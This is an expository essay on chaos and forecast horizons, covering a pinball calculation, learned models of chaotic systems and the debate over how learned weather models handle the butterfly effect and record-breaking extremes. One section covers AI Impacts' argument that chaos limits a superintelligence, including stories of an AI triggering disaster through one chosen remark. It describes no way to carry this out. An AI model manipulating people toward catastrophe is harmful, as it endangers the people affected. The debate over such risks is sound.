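Tiny differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict it. A failed forecast therefore indicates a flaw in a learned model only if it fails before that limit. Some learned weather models are flawed in another way, because small differences hardly grow in them at all, unlike in the real atmosphere.

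### How far ahead anyone can predict

Let δ₀ be the error in measuring the starting state. In a simple chaotic system, the error after a time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

The starting error is inside the logarithm, so measuring k times more precisely adds ln(k)/λ to the horizon, however good the measurement already was.

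In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this to a simplified pinball table. It is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces between three round bumpers with a radius R of 2 cm and gaps L of 5 cm. Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved bumper at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they reach the next bumper, the distance between them is at least

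d × 2L/R = 5d

A glancing hit separates the two balls even more. If the starting uncertainty is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, and each collision multiplies it by 5, then 12 collisions multiply it by 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the bumper's radius, so one ball could hit the bumper in the middle while the other missed it.

| Starting uncertainty | Collisions until it reaches 1 cm |
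|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 2.9 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.2 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.4 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above and lets us predict about four more collisions. Better engineering can't improve precision much beyond the last row, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

Weather forecasts have a stricter limit. Errors in small features, such as thunderclouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. Suppose measuring the largest features gives five days of forecast, and each halving of the smallest measured feature adds 60% as much time as the step before. The total is 5 + 3 + 1.8 + …, which never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.6), or 12.5 days, however fine the measurements become. These figures are invented, but *Can AI-Based Weather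 Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the real limit at about two weeks, based on theory and physics-based simulations, and reserves the term "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit.

### Whether chaos caps intelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited skill. It defines a superintelligence as something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Skilled action often depends on predicting its results, and every prediction starts with some error, whether from instruments, approximate theories, outside disturbances or quantum effects. In a chaotic system that error eventually ruins the prediction, and no amount of thought can recover information that nobody measured, so the system "offers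 diminishing returns to intelligence".

Their example is weather forecasting, which has improved at a roughly steady pace. They guess that this is because computing power and the difficulty of forecasting have both grown exponentially, which would fit the logarithm in the horizon formula. They accept that a predictor can often work out a chaotic system's statistics, such as how often it rains in June, though in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

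A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), extends the argument to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so even a very accurate copy of a brain might soon diverge from the original. The page also dismisses stories in which an AI makes one carefully chosen remark that sets off a long chain of events ending in disaster, because no intelligence could foresee every link in the chain.

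Critics reply that real pinball players don't need to predict 12 bounces. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, which keeps it away from the bumpers. AI Impacts concedes that an AI could outplay people by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table or by reacting faster.

An agent can also control a chaotic system while it runs. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm and a magnet corrects its path after every collision. The error grows to 0.5 mm by the next collision, and the magnet then cuts it back to 0.1 mm. In this simplified picture, the ball could follow a planned path for a million collisions. Without the magnet, predictions from the same camera would be useful for fewer than three collisions.

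Correcting errors as they grow is a good answer to the claim that chaos limits skill, but only if the agent has continuous access to the system and its corrections are fast and strong enough. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. An agent that loses contact with the system is again limited by how far ahead it can predict. The argument from chaos therefore still applies to long plans that have to run unattended, such as the one that begins with a single remark.

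A second reply is that the limits on predicting chaotic systems leave plenty of room for advantage elsewhere. For example, computers have been better at chess than the best people since 1997. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive abilities than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts points out that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the same data. It considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

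The second reply seems right to me. The pinball calculation gives the limit on performance for one narrow task, but it can't show how close people are to the limit on other tasks. People have landed on the moon, so chaos doesn't make planning futile in general.

### Learned models of chaotic equations

The horizon formula assumes that the system's rules are known. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and four colleagues tested a model that had to learn them from data. They used reservoir computing, in which a large network has fixed, random connections. The data trigger activity in the network, and training adjusts only the weights that turn this activity into an output, which takes a single linear regression. To forecast, the network takes its last output as its next input.

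The data came from a simulation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes, among other things, the unsteady front of a flame. The forecast stayed close to the simulation for about eight Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Over eight Lyapunov times an error grows by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so the model did about as well as the exact equations would have done with a starting error 1/3,000 the size of the error that ruins the forecast. Few real instruments measure a whole system that precisely, so in practice knowing the equations might have added little.

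Pathak's network learned one system from a long record of it. More recent general-purpose models take a short stretch of data from a system that was not in their training data and predict what comes next, without further training. *ChaosNexus* (2025) describes one trained on a large collection of different chaotic systems. FEDformer, an existing forecasting network trained on the same collection for comparison, failed to capture the Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a simple model of moving air. Varied training data was evidently not enough without a suitable network design.

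*Context parroting* (2025) compares general-purpose forecasting models with a very simple method that searches the data it has been given for a passage resembling the most recent values, then copies what came next. On chaotic systems, this method beat the general-purpose models tested. One of them, Chronos, did extremely well on the Lorenz system by copying in much the same way. The others underestimated the swings, and some of their forecasts quickly settled near the average.

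Training on squared error encourages a model to predict values near the average. Beyond the prediction horizon, the possible futures are spread over the system's whole range of behavior, so their conditional mean is close to the long-run average. A flat line at that level gives a low squared error, but the real system never settles to a constant value.

A forecaster can instead aim to reproduce the system's statistics, which often remain predictable beyond the horizon. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduced DynaMix, a model that does this for systems it has not seen. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) then reduced DynaMix to a two-parameter version that remained highly competitive with far larger models. A related one-parameter family of methods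 ranges from parroting to chaotic forecasts. Good results on these systems may therefore require much less learned knowledge than the size of the models suggests.

### When the same equations produce new behaviour

DynaMix still has severe difficulty with tipping points and with statistics that change over time. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two other general models on a simulated food chain, both in its safe regime and when it collapses. Panda, which had been trained on chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles and then became inaccurate. Chronos-2 had limited accuracy even in the short term. Chaos alone could explain part of the long-term failure, but a model can also fail to predict a collapse in a system without chaos.

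Let x be the size of an animal population, with 1 as the most its habitat supports, and suppose that

growth rate = x × (x − 0.2) × (1 − x)

Above 0.2 the population recovers to 1, and below 0.2 it dies out, perhaps because the animals can't find mates. Suppose a model trains only on populations between 0.9 and 1. In that range the straight line 0.8 × (1 − x) fits the growth rate well. At x = 0.1 the line gives a growth rate of 0.72, a rapid recovery, but the true rate is −0.009, so the population is slowly dying out.

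More data from the same range would hardly help a model that fits a straight line. A biologist who knew the form of the equation but not the threshold could calculate the threshold from the same data, because the slope near x = 1 equals 1 minus the threshold. A measured slope of 0.8, for example, gives a threshold of 0.2. The biologist could then predict a collapse without having seen one. The training data contained the necessary information, but using it required knowing the form of the equation. The prediction also depends on that form being right, and real ecosystems rarely follow such a neat equation.

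### Tiny errors in learned weather models

Learned weather models train on decades of past weather without being given the equations of motion. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, reproduced the growth of tiny errors, and compared it with ICON, a physics-based model. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The paper measured the spread of the forecasts by adding the variances of the east–west and north–south winds.

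When the starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in real forecasts, the two models behaved similarly, although Pangu's spread after three days was only about half of ICON's. The researchers then made the differences a thousand times smaller, so the starting spread, measured as variance, was a million times smaller. ICON's spread grew rapidly within hours. Pangu's only tripled in three days, ending about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Both models predicted the actual winds three days ahead about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the difference.

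After the first day of the test with realistic differences, Pangu's spread grew by a factor of about 2.2 a day. At that rate, if the starting error were a thousand times smaller, the forecasts would take about 17 days longer to reach the same spread, and another thousandfold reduction would add 17 more. Pangu therefore behaves like a simple chaotic system, which has no upper limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. In the model, accurate enough measurements would make it possible to forecast the weather months ahead, which is not true of the real atmosphere.

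In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested six learned models with different designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth of small errors. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on whether the forecast ran on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor. Selz and Craig think the training data is the likely cause, because the models' size and design made little difference.

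Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the training data, which leave out small, fast features such as individual clouds. A model therefore learns only their average effect on larger features. Errors grow fastest in the small features, so leaving them out may help explain why these models forecast so well.

They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed rapid error growth much like the real system's. Models given only the slow variables at longer intervals did not, but their forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour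 version showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

The 1-hour version of Pangu could lose accuracy even if the missing detail played no part, because it has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds its own error. Its early error growth was also not always strongest where it was raining, contrary to what physics-based simulations suggest. The artificial system is stronger evidence because researchers could also add the fast variables to it without changing the time step.

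### Noise in the forecast of Hurricane Florence

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested how a learned weather model from the chip company NVIDIA handles large errors in its starting data, rather than tiny ones. They took the weather on 13 September 2018, shortly before Florence struck the US east coast, and added independent random noise to all 73 variables at every grid point. The noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's normal variation, and they made 30 forecasts at each level, each covering 84 hours.

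The predicted track was about as accurate with up to 10% noise as with none. It began to drift at 20%, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model underestimated the storm's strength at every noise level, including zero, so noise can't be the main cause of that error.

Noise that is independent at each grid point is fairly easy to remove. The grid points are about 28 km apart, so an area 500 km across contains roughly 300 of them. Averaging over that area shrinks the noise by a factor of about 17, from 20% to little more than 1%. Real measurement errors are often similar across a whole region, for example where there are few weather stations, and averaging does not remove these shared errors.

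The model's forecasts became nonsense within a few steps when the noise had a bias that pushed a variable in the same direction everywhere. But this noise was much more severe than its percentages suggest, because the researchers set the bias as a share of each variable's average value. Air pressure at sea level averages about 1,010 hectopascals, so even the smallest bias, 2%, shifts it by about 20 hectopascals, which is more than its normal variation.

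In another test, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the starting weather with random numbers. Within 84 hours, the model had turned them into smooth, realistic-looking maps of sea-level pressure. Other variables still showed some signs of the bad input, including patches of negative humidity, which is physically impossible.

### When stability is a fault

Some stability under noise is useful, because a slight error in one thermometer should not ruin a forecast. But when the input is meaningless, a realistic map is worse than obvious nonsense, because the forecaster has no reason to distrust it. Checking for impossible values, such as negative humidity, could catch some bad inputs, but not all.

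The model's tendency towards ordinary weather may also weaken unusual features that are real. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that its bias towards smooth, common patterns may lead it to misjudge how strong extreme storms get and how long they last.

Stability can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting states and treat close agreement as a sign of confidence. If the real atmosphere would have amplified those differences but the model damps them, the forecasts agree too closely and their stated probabilities are poorly calibrated. The researchers in the Florence experiment couldn't tell whether this happened, because they didn't run a physics-based model with the same noise. They also studied only one storm, so they couldn't compare the spread of the forecasts with how often the forecasts were wrong.

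Newer models learn to produce a realistic spread of forecasts directly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a leading physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each. For features thousands of kilometres across, the spread grew at a realistic rate in all four. The paper reports that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but most of the evidence comes from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS. It started with far too little spread in features about 400 km across, and the spread did not grow as it should have. In the other three, the spread at that scale started about as large as the atmosphere allows, so it had no room to grow.

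The missing error growth at small scales may do little harm to a forecast of next week's large storms. It matters more to a weather service deciding whether to pay for better instruments, because a model without that growth would exaggerate how much further ahead the service could forecast with them.

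## Learned weather models and record-breaking weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each cell will change over the next few minutes. A learned weather model is a neural network without these equations. It learns from pairs of weather maps a few hours apart to predict the later map from the earlier one. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and usually use data from 1979 onward. Learned models run thousands of times faster than physics-based models and are often more accurate on average.

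Record-breaking weather is rare, so a learned model may have no example of it to train on. It still follows the same equations of motion as other weather, so there is a pattern to find, and physics-based models offer a direct comparison. Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether learned models do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather, and much of that disagreement was about how to score a forecast.

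### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from FourCastNet's training data and then tested the model on storms of that strength. FourCastNet is the predecessor of the model in the Hurricane Florence experiment. Hurricanes and typhoons are tropical cyclones, which forecasters grade from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre.

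The full training set covered 1979 to 2015. For a second set, the researchers removed every weather map with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all storms of Category 3 or above. For a third set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. The last two sets each left out the strong storms of only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

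Sun and colleagues trained five models on each of the five training sets and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so the five models trained on each set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the models with full training data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. The other storms showed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was weak, the storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening near the 988-hectopascal limit.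 If the storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, the model weakened it towards strengths found in its training data.

A forecaster would have had no warning of the error, because all 255 forecasts agreed that Lee would be far weaker than it was.

A smaller training set alone does not explain this fault, because models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well as those trained on all of it. The models trained without strong storms scored about the same as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and Category 1 and 2 storms, so ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault either.

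Their training data contained pressures below 988 hectopascals, but only in storms outside the tropics. Those examples didn't help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its winds strengthen markedly as its pressure falls. A storm in the middle latitudes gets its energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and low pressure there often comes with light winds. The model responds to the whole pattern of pressure, wind and moisture, so examples that resemble a tropical cyclone only in pressure are not enough.

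Training on strong storms from one ocean did help models forecast strong storms in another. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and on 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that basin than models trained without strong storms from anywhere. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input implicitly contains the location, so a model could have learned separate patterns for each ocean.

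Even the models trained on the full data had not properly learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, well above the surface, the pressure difference pulling air inwards balances the forces pushing the rotating air outwards. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not maintain this balance, and those from the full models were hardly better than those from the models trained without strong storms. The full models probably forecast Category 5 storms well because their training data included examples, not because they had learned more of the underlying physics.

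The experiment covers one type of model and one kind of weather. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end processors. Sun and colleagues did not test other learned models, but expect them to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Category 5 storms are rare, but the weather breaks a local record somewhere on Earth almost every day. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used such records for a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many meteorologists consider HRES the leading physics-based model.

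The researchers divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. A record was any value more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, so an unusually mild January day could count as a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day in every cell, fewer than one reading in a thousand was a heat record, so records hardly affect an average score.

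Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind more accurately. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and the gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the old record. The errors of HRES grew far less, and hardly at all for cold records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

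In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in the same article that the three learned models belong to an older generation. They give a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes, and this became the basis of the main reply.

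### The average of possible futures

Training on squared error pushes a single-number forecast towards the conditional mean, which can hide a possible record. Suppose the weather a few days from now has ten equally likely futures. In nine of them the temperature reaches 38 degrees, and in one it reaches 43. The local record is 40. The conditional mean is

(9 × 38 + 1 × 43) / 10 = 38.5

A forecast of 38.5 has an average squared error of 2.25, the lowest of any single number. A forecast of 38 gives 2.5, and a forecast of 40 gives 4.5. Even a perfect model of this kind would therefore never forecast that the record will fall. The right forecast includes a 10% chance of 43 degrees, which a single number can't express. Some learned models train on the absolute error instead, which favours the median. The median here is 38, so the possibility of 43 degrees would not affect the forecast.

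The same arithmetic produces errors that grow with the margin. If the hot future reaches M degrees instead of 43, then on the hot day the forecast is too low by

M − (0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × M) = 0.9 × (M − 38)

Every extra degree of heat adds 0.9 degrees to the error. This forecaster knows the exact chances, yet on a graph it would look like a model that can't go beyond its training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean will fall further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes. Errors that grow with the margin are therefore weak evidence of such a limit.

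HRES is a single run of the physical equations, so it resembles one of the ten futures more than their average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such a run isn't directly comparable with a conditional mean, because the run doesn't shrink towards the average.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better on record days. In the example, a run that picked one of the ten futures at random would show 43 degrees on only one hot day in ten and would be 5 degrees too low on the other nine. Its root mean squared error on hot days would be √(0.9 × 25), or 4.7 degrees, slightly worse than the 4.5 degrees of the conditional mean. A single run can have a lower error on record days than an ideal forecast of the mean only if it has better information, forecasts extremes too often, or is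 scored against data that give it some advantage. Later papers found signs of the last two.

### Scoring only the days that broke records

Someone who forecasts 43 degrees every day will be exactly right on every hot day and 5 degrees too high on all the others. A test that scores only the hot days would give them a perfect score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because careful forecasters score worse on such a test than people who always predict disaster. If Y is the temperature and t the record, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error over all days is the mean of Y. Over record days only, it is the mean of Y given that Y exceeds t, however unlikely a record is.

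A threshold-weighted score avoids this by keeping every day in the test but counting only the part of the forecast that lies beyond the record. Let p(z) be the forecast chance that the temperature will exceed z, and let o(z) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For a single temperature z, the squared difference between them is the Brier score. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up these squared differences for every temperature above the record:

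score = ∫ [ p(z) − o(z) ]² dz, for z from t upwards

A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of 43 degrees has p(z) = 0.1 for all temperatures between 40 and 43. On a day that reaches 43 degrees, the score is 0.9² × 3, or 2.43. On any other day it is 0.1² × 3, or 0.03. If 10% of days reach 43 degrees, the average score is 0.27, and stating any other chance would raise it.

The table compares four forecasters in this example. For the one who gives probabilities, the squared errors use the mean of the forecast.

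| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, hot days only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38.5 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 0.30 |
| Always 43 | 22.50 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| One of the ten futures at random | 4.50 | 22.50 | 0.54 |
| 10% chance of 43, 90% chance of 38 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 0.27 |

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for the dilemma. In one, they used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. In the other, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various amounts, which should help a model that is merely too cautious, and counted hits and false alarms at each setting. HRES stayed ahead in both checks, so the dilemma alone is unlikely to explain their result.

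The researchers' main comparison had another weak point, because they scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against the ECMWF analysis, the centre's own estimate of the weather at the moment each forecast begins. This is common practice, and they got the same outcome when they repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather scored against the ECMWF analysis. But the choice of dataset mattered more for records than for ordinary weather.

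### Rankings that change with the score

A single-number forecast can warn of a record temperature even if the forecast itself never reaches the record. Suppose that a model's forecasts of 38.5 degrees precede a record one time in ten, and its forecasts of 38 degrees never do. Anyone who knows this can read a forecast of 38.5 degrees as a 10% chance of a record.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) translates forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi into probabilities in this way, assuming only that a higher forecast should mean a higher range of outcomes. The paper then calculates the threshold-weighted CRPS for forecasts from 2020. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking stayed much the same at thresholds as high as the historical record. Because the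 method works out the translation from the same data it scores, it measures how much information the forecasts contained, which is more than anyone could have used at the time.

The disagreement with the earlier result led to a second paper in October, co-written by Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of the record study. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the score. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, on the same 2022 records and against the same ECMWF analysis.

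As before, HRES generally did best when only the days with records counted. With a threshold-weighted version of the squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did much worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. When the forecasts were converted into probabilities, neither HRES nor the learned models did consistently better.

The table helps explain this. A miss is a record the model didn't forecast. The false alarm columns give the share of a model's record forecasts that did not come true. The figures combine forecasts for one to ten days ahead.

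| Model | Heat records missed (%) | Heat false alarms (%) | Wind records missed (%) | Wind false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 65 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 91 | 68 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 90 | 36 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 96 | 76 |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora forecast fewer than half as many. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES caught 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised 11. Switching from Aurora to HRES would add 26 correct warnings and 88 false alarms. The switch makes sense if missing a record does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for dangerous heat. But a weather service could also keep Aurora and issue warnings at a lower forecast temperature.

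The threshold-weighted squared error has its own bias. When the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record but on opposite sides of it, it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. It also gives the same score to every forecast below the record, so a model that never forecasts a record can do well. Biegert and colleagues accept that this measure favours learned models trained on squared error, just as scoring only the record days favours HRES.

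They also separated how much information the forecasts contained about coming records from how well the forecast values were calibrated. All four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information, with Pangu-Weather's a little behind, and the models differed mainly in calibration. So for single-number forecasts of local records, much of the dispute is about how bold or cautious a forecaster should be, and the choice of score determines the answer.

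### Learned models that give probabilities

Newer learned models forecast a set of possible futures, called an ensemble, as physics-based models already did. In the example above, about five forecasts in a good ensemble of 50 would reach 43 degrees. Because both kinds of model now produce ensembles, researchers can compare them directly.

Wessel and colleagues tested how well two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, forecast heat over land in 2022. They compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21% better for GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022,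 when London broke its local record, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was still too cool 12 hours in advance, while the learned ensembles gave the observed temperature a substantial chance.

The physics-based ensemble did poorly in large part because its forecasts were too similar to each other. A standard statistical correction, which adjusts their average and spread using past errors, reduced the share of completely missed records to between 9 and 16%, as low as for the learned models. The correction also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, but the learned models still scored better. The learned models seem to beat the raw physics-based ensemble by a wide margin, and by a smaller one after the kind of correction that weather services routinely apply.

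These results also depend on the dataset used as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records by the paper's definition and the ECMWF analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains and along coasts, partly because the ECMWF analysis has finer detail. The learned ensembles had received extra training on that analysis. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead, most of the ensembles' advantage disappeared, and at some lead times they fell behind.

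Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, because neither learned model was trained on them directly. The learned ensembles again did better, by 7 to 19% on the Brier score for records. But all the ensembles did worse at single stations. The learned ensembles had no forecast hot enough for about half of the station records, and the physics-based ensemble had none for 62 to 63% of them.

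### Further beyond the record

A record can fall by a tenth of a degree or by five degrees, and the original claim was that learned models do worse as the margin grows. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this with ensembles. They measured the depth of a new heat record as

k = (new value − old record) / s

where s is the standard deviation, from year to year, of the highest value in that calendar month. If the hottest July reading at some place typically varies by 1.5 degrees and the old record is 40, then k = 2 means 43 degrees.

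The test compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, with a physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. It used records from 1979 to 2021 and treated ERA5 as the truth. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55 to 62% better at k = 2. For cold, it was 34 to 41% better at the record and 20 to 42% better at k = 2.

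The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based one at the record, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at k = 2, only one of the four was still better.

WeatherNext 2's growing lead on heat does not show that it is better at predicting extraordinary heatwaves. Only 28 heat readings in the test went beyond k = 2, and several may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Its better overall score came from the times when no such heat occurred, because the physics-based ensemble forecast heat that extreme about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, and judging the models by the 28 readings alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

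The evidence for cold is better. In forecasts made two days ahead for the 203 readings beyond k = 2, all four learned ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the 2020 comparison of single-number forecasts, this time scoring every model against the same data. For heat and cold records two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against the ECMWF analysis. The learned models' apparent failure on temperature in the original study therefore depended heavily on the choice of dataset. For the strength of wind records, HRES had the smaller errors against both datasets.

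### Paths and winds of tropical cyclones

The weak results for wind matter most in tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast started 12 hours before the first wind report for the storm and ran for 15 days. The paper scored the storm's path by how much probability an ensemble gave to the places where the storm actually went. This works better than measuring the distance to the average path, because an ensemble may split into two groups, and the average would then fall in the empty area between them.

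On the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on this measure about 90% of the time. GenCast, another learned model, beat it 78% of the time. An older version of GenCast had beaten it 68% of the time on the earlier group of storms. FGN also did better at locating the area of strongest wind around the storm.

However, peak winds in both FGN and GenCast were too weak for roughly the first half of the forecast, while those in the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the ECMWF analysis. The training data is a more likely cause than the conditional mean. Cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5 itself, and the storms in both learned models were about as strong as those in ERA5, despite extra training on the ECMWF analysis, where storms are stronger. The conditional mean is a poor explanation because the researchers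 took the peak wind in each separate forecast before averaging, and they treated the physics-based ensemble the same way.

The models forecast storms that were too weak, but they had still learned how wind and pressure are related. Storms with lower pressure had stronger winds. When Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecasts by peak wind and by lowest pressure, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 of the ECMWF analysis.

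Accurate forecasts of a cyclone's path give little evidence of how a model handles unprecedented weather. Sun and colleagues note that large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine where a cyclone goes, and in their experiment even the models trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths correctly. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms known to have formed, so their test doesn't measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never appear.

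### Local records and unprecedented storms

Work from 2026 has settled part of the dispute by showing that learned models can forecast heat and cold beyond the local record. The best learned ensembles usually do this better than the leading physics-based ensemble, and otherwise about as well. Most of the evidence comes from a single year, 2022. The evidence for wind is mixed, and learned models still underestimate cyclone winds.

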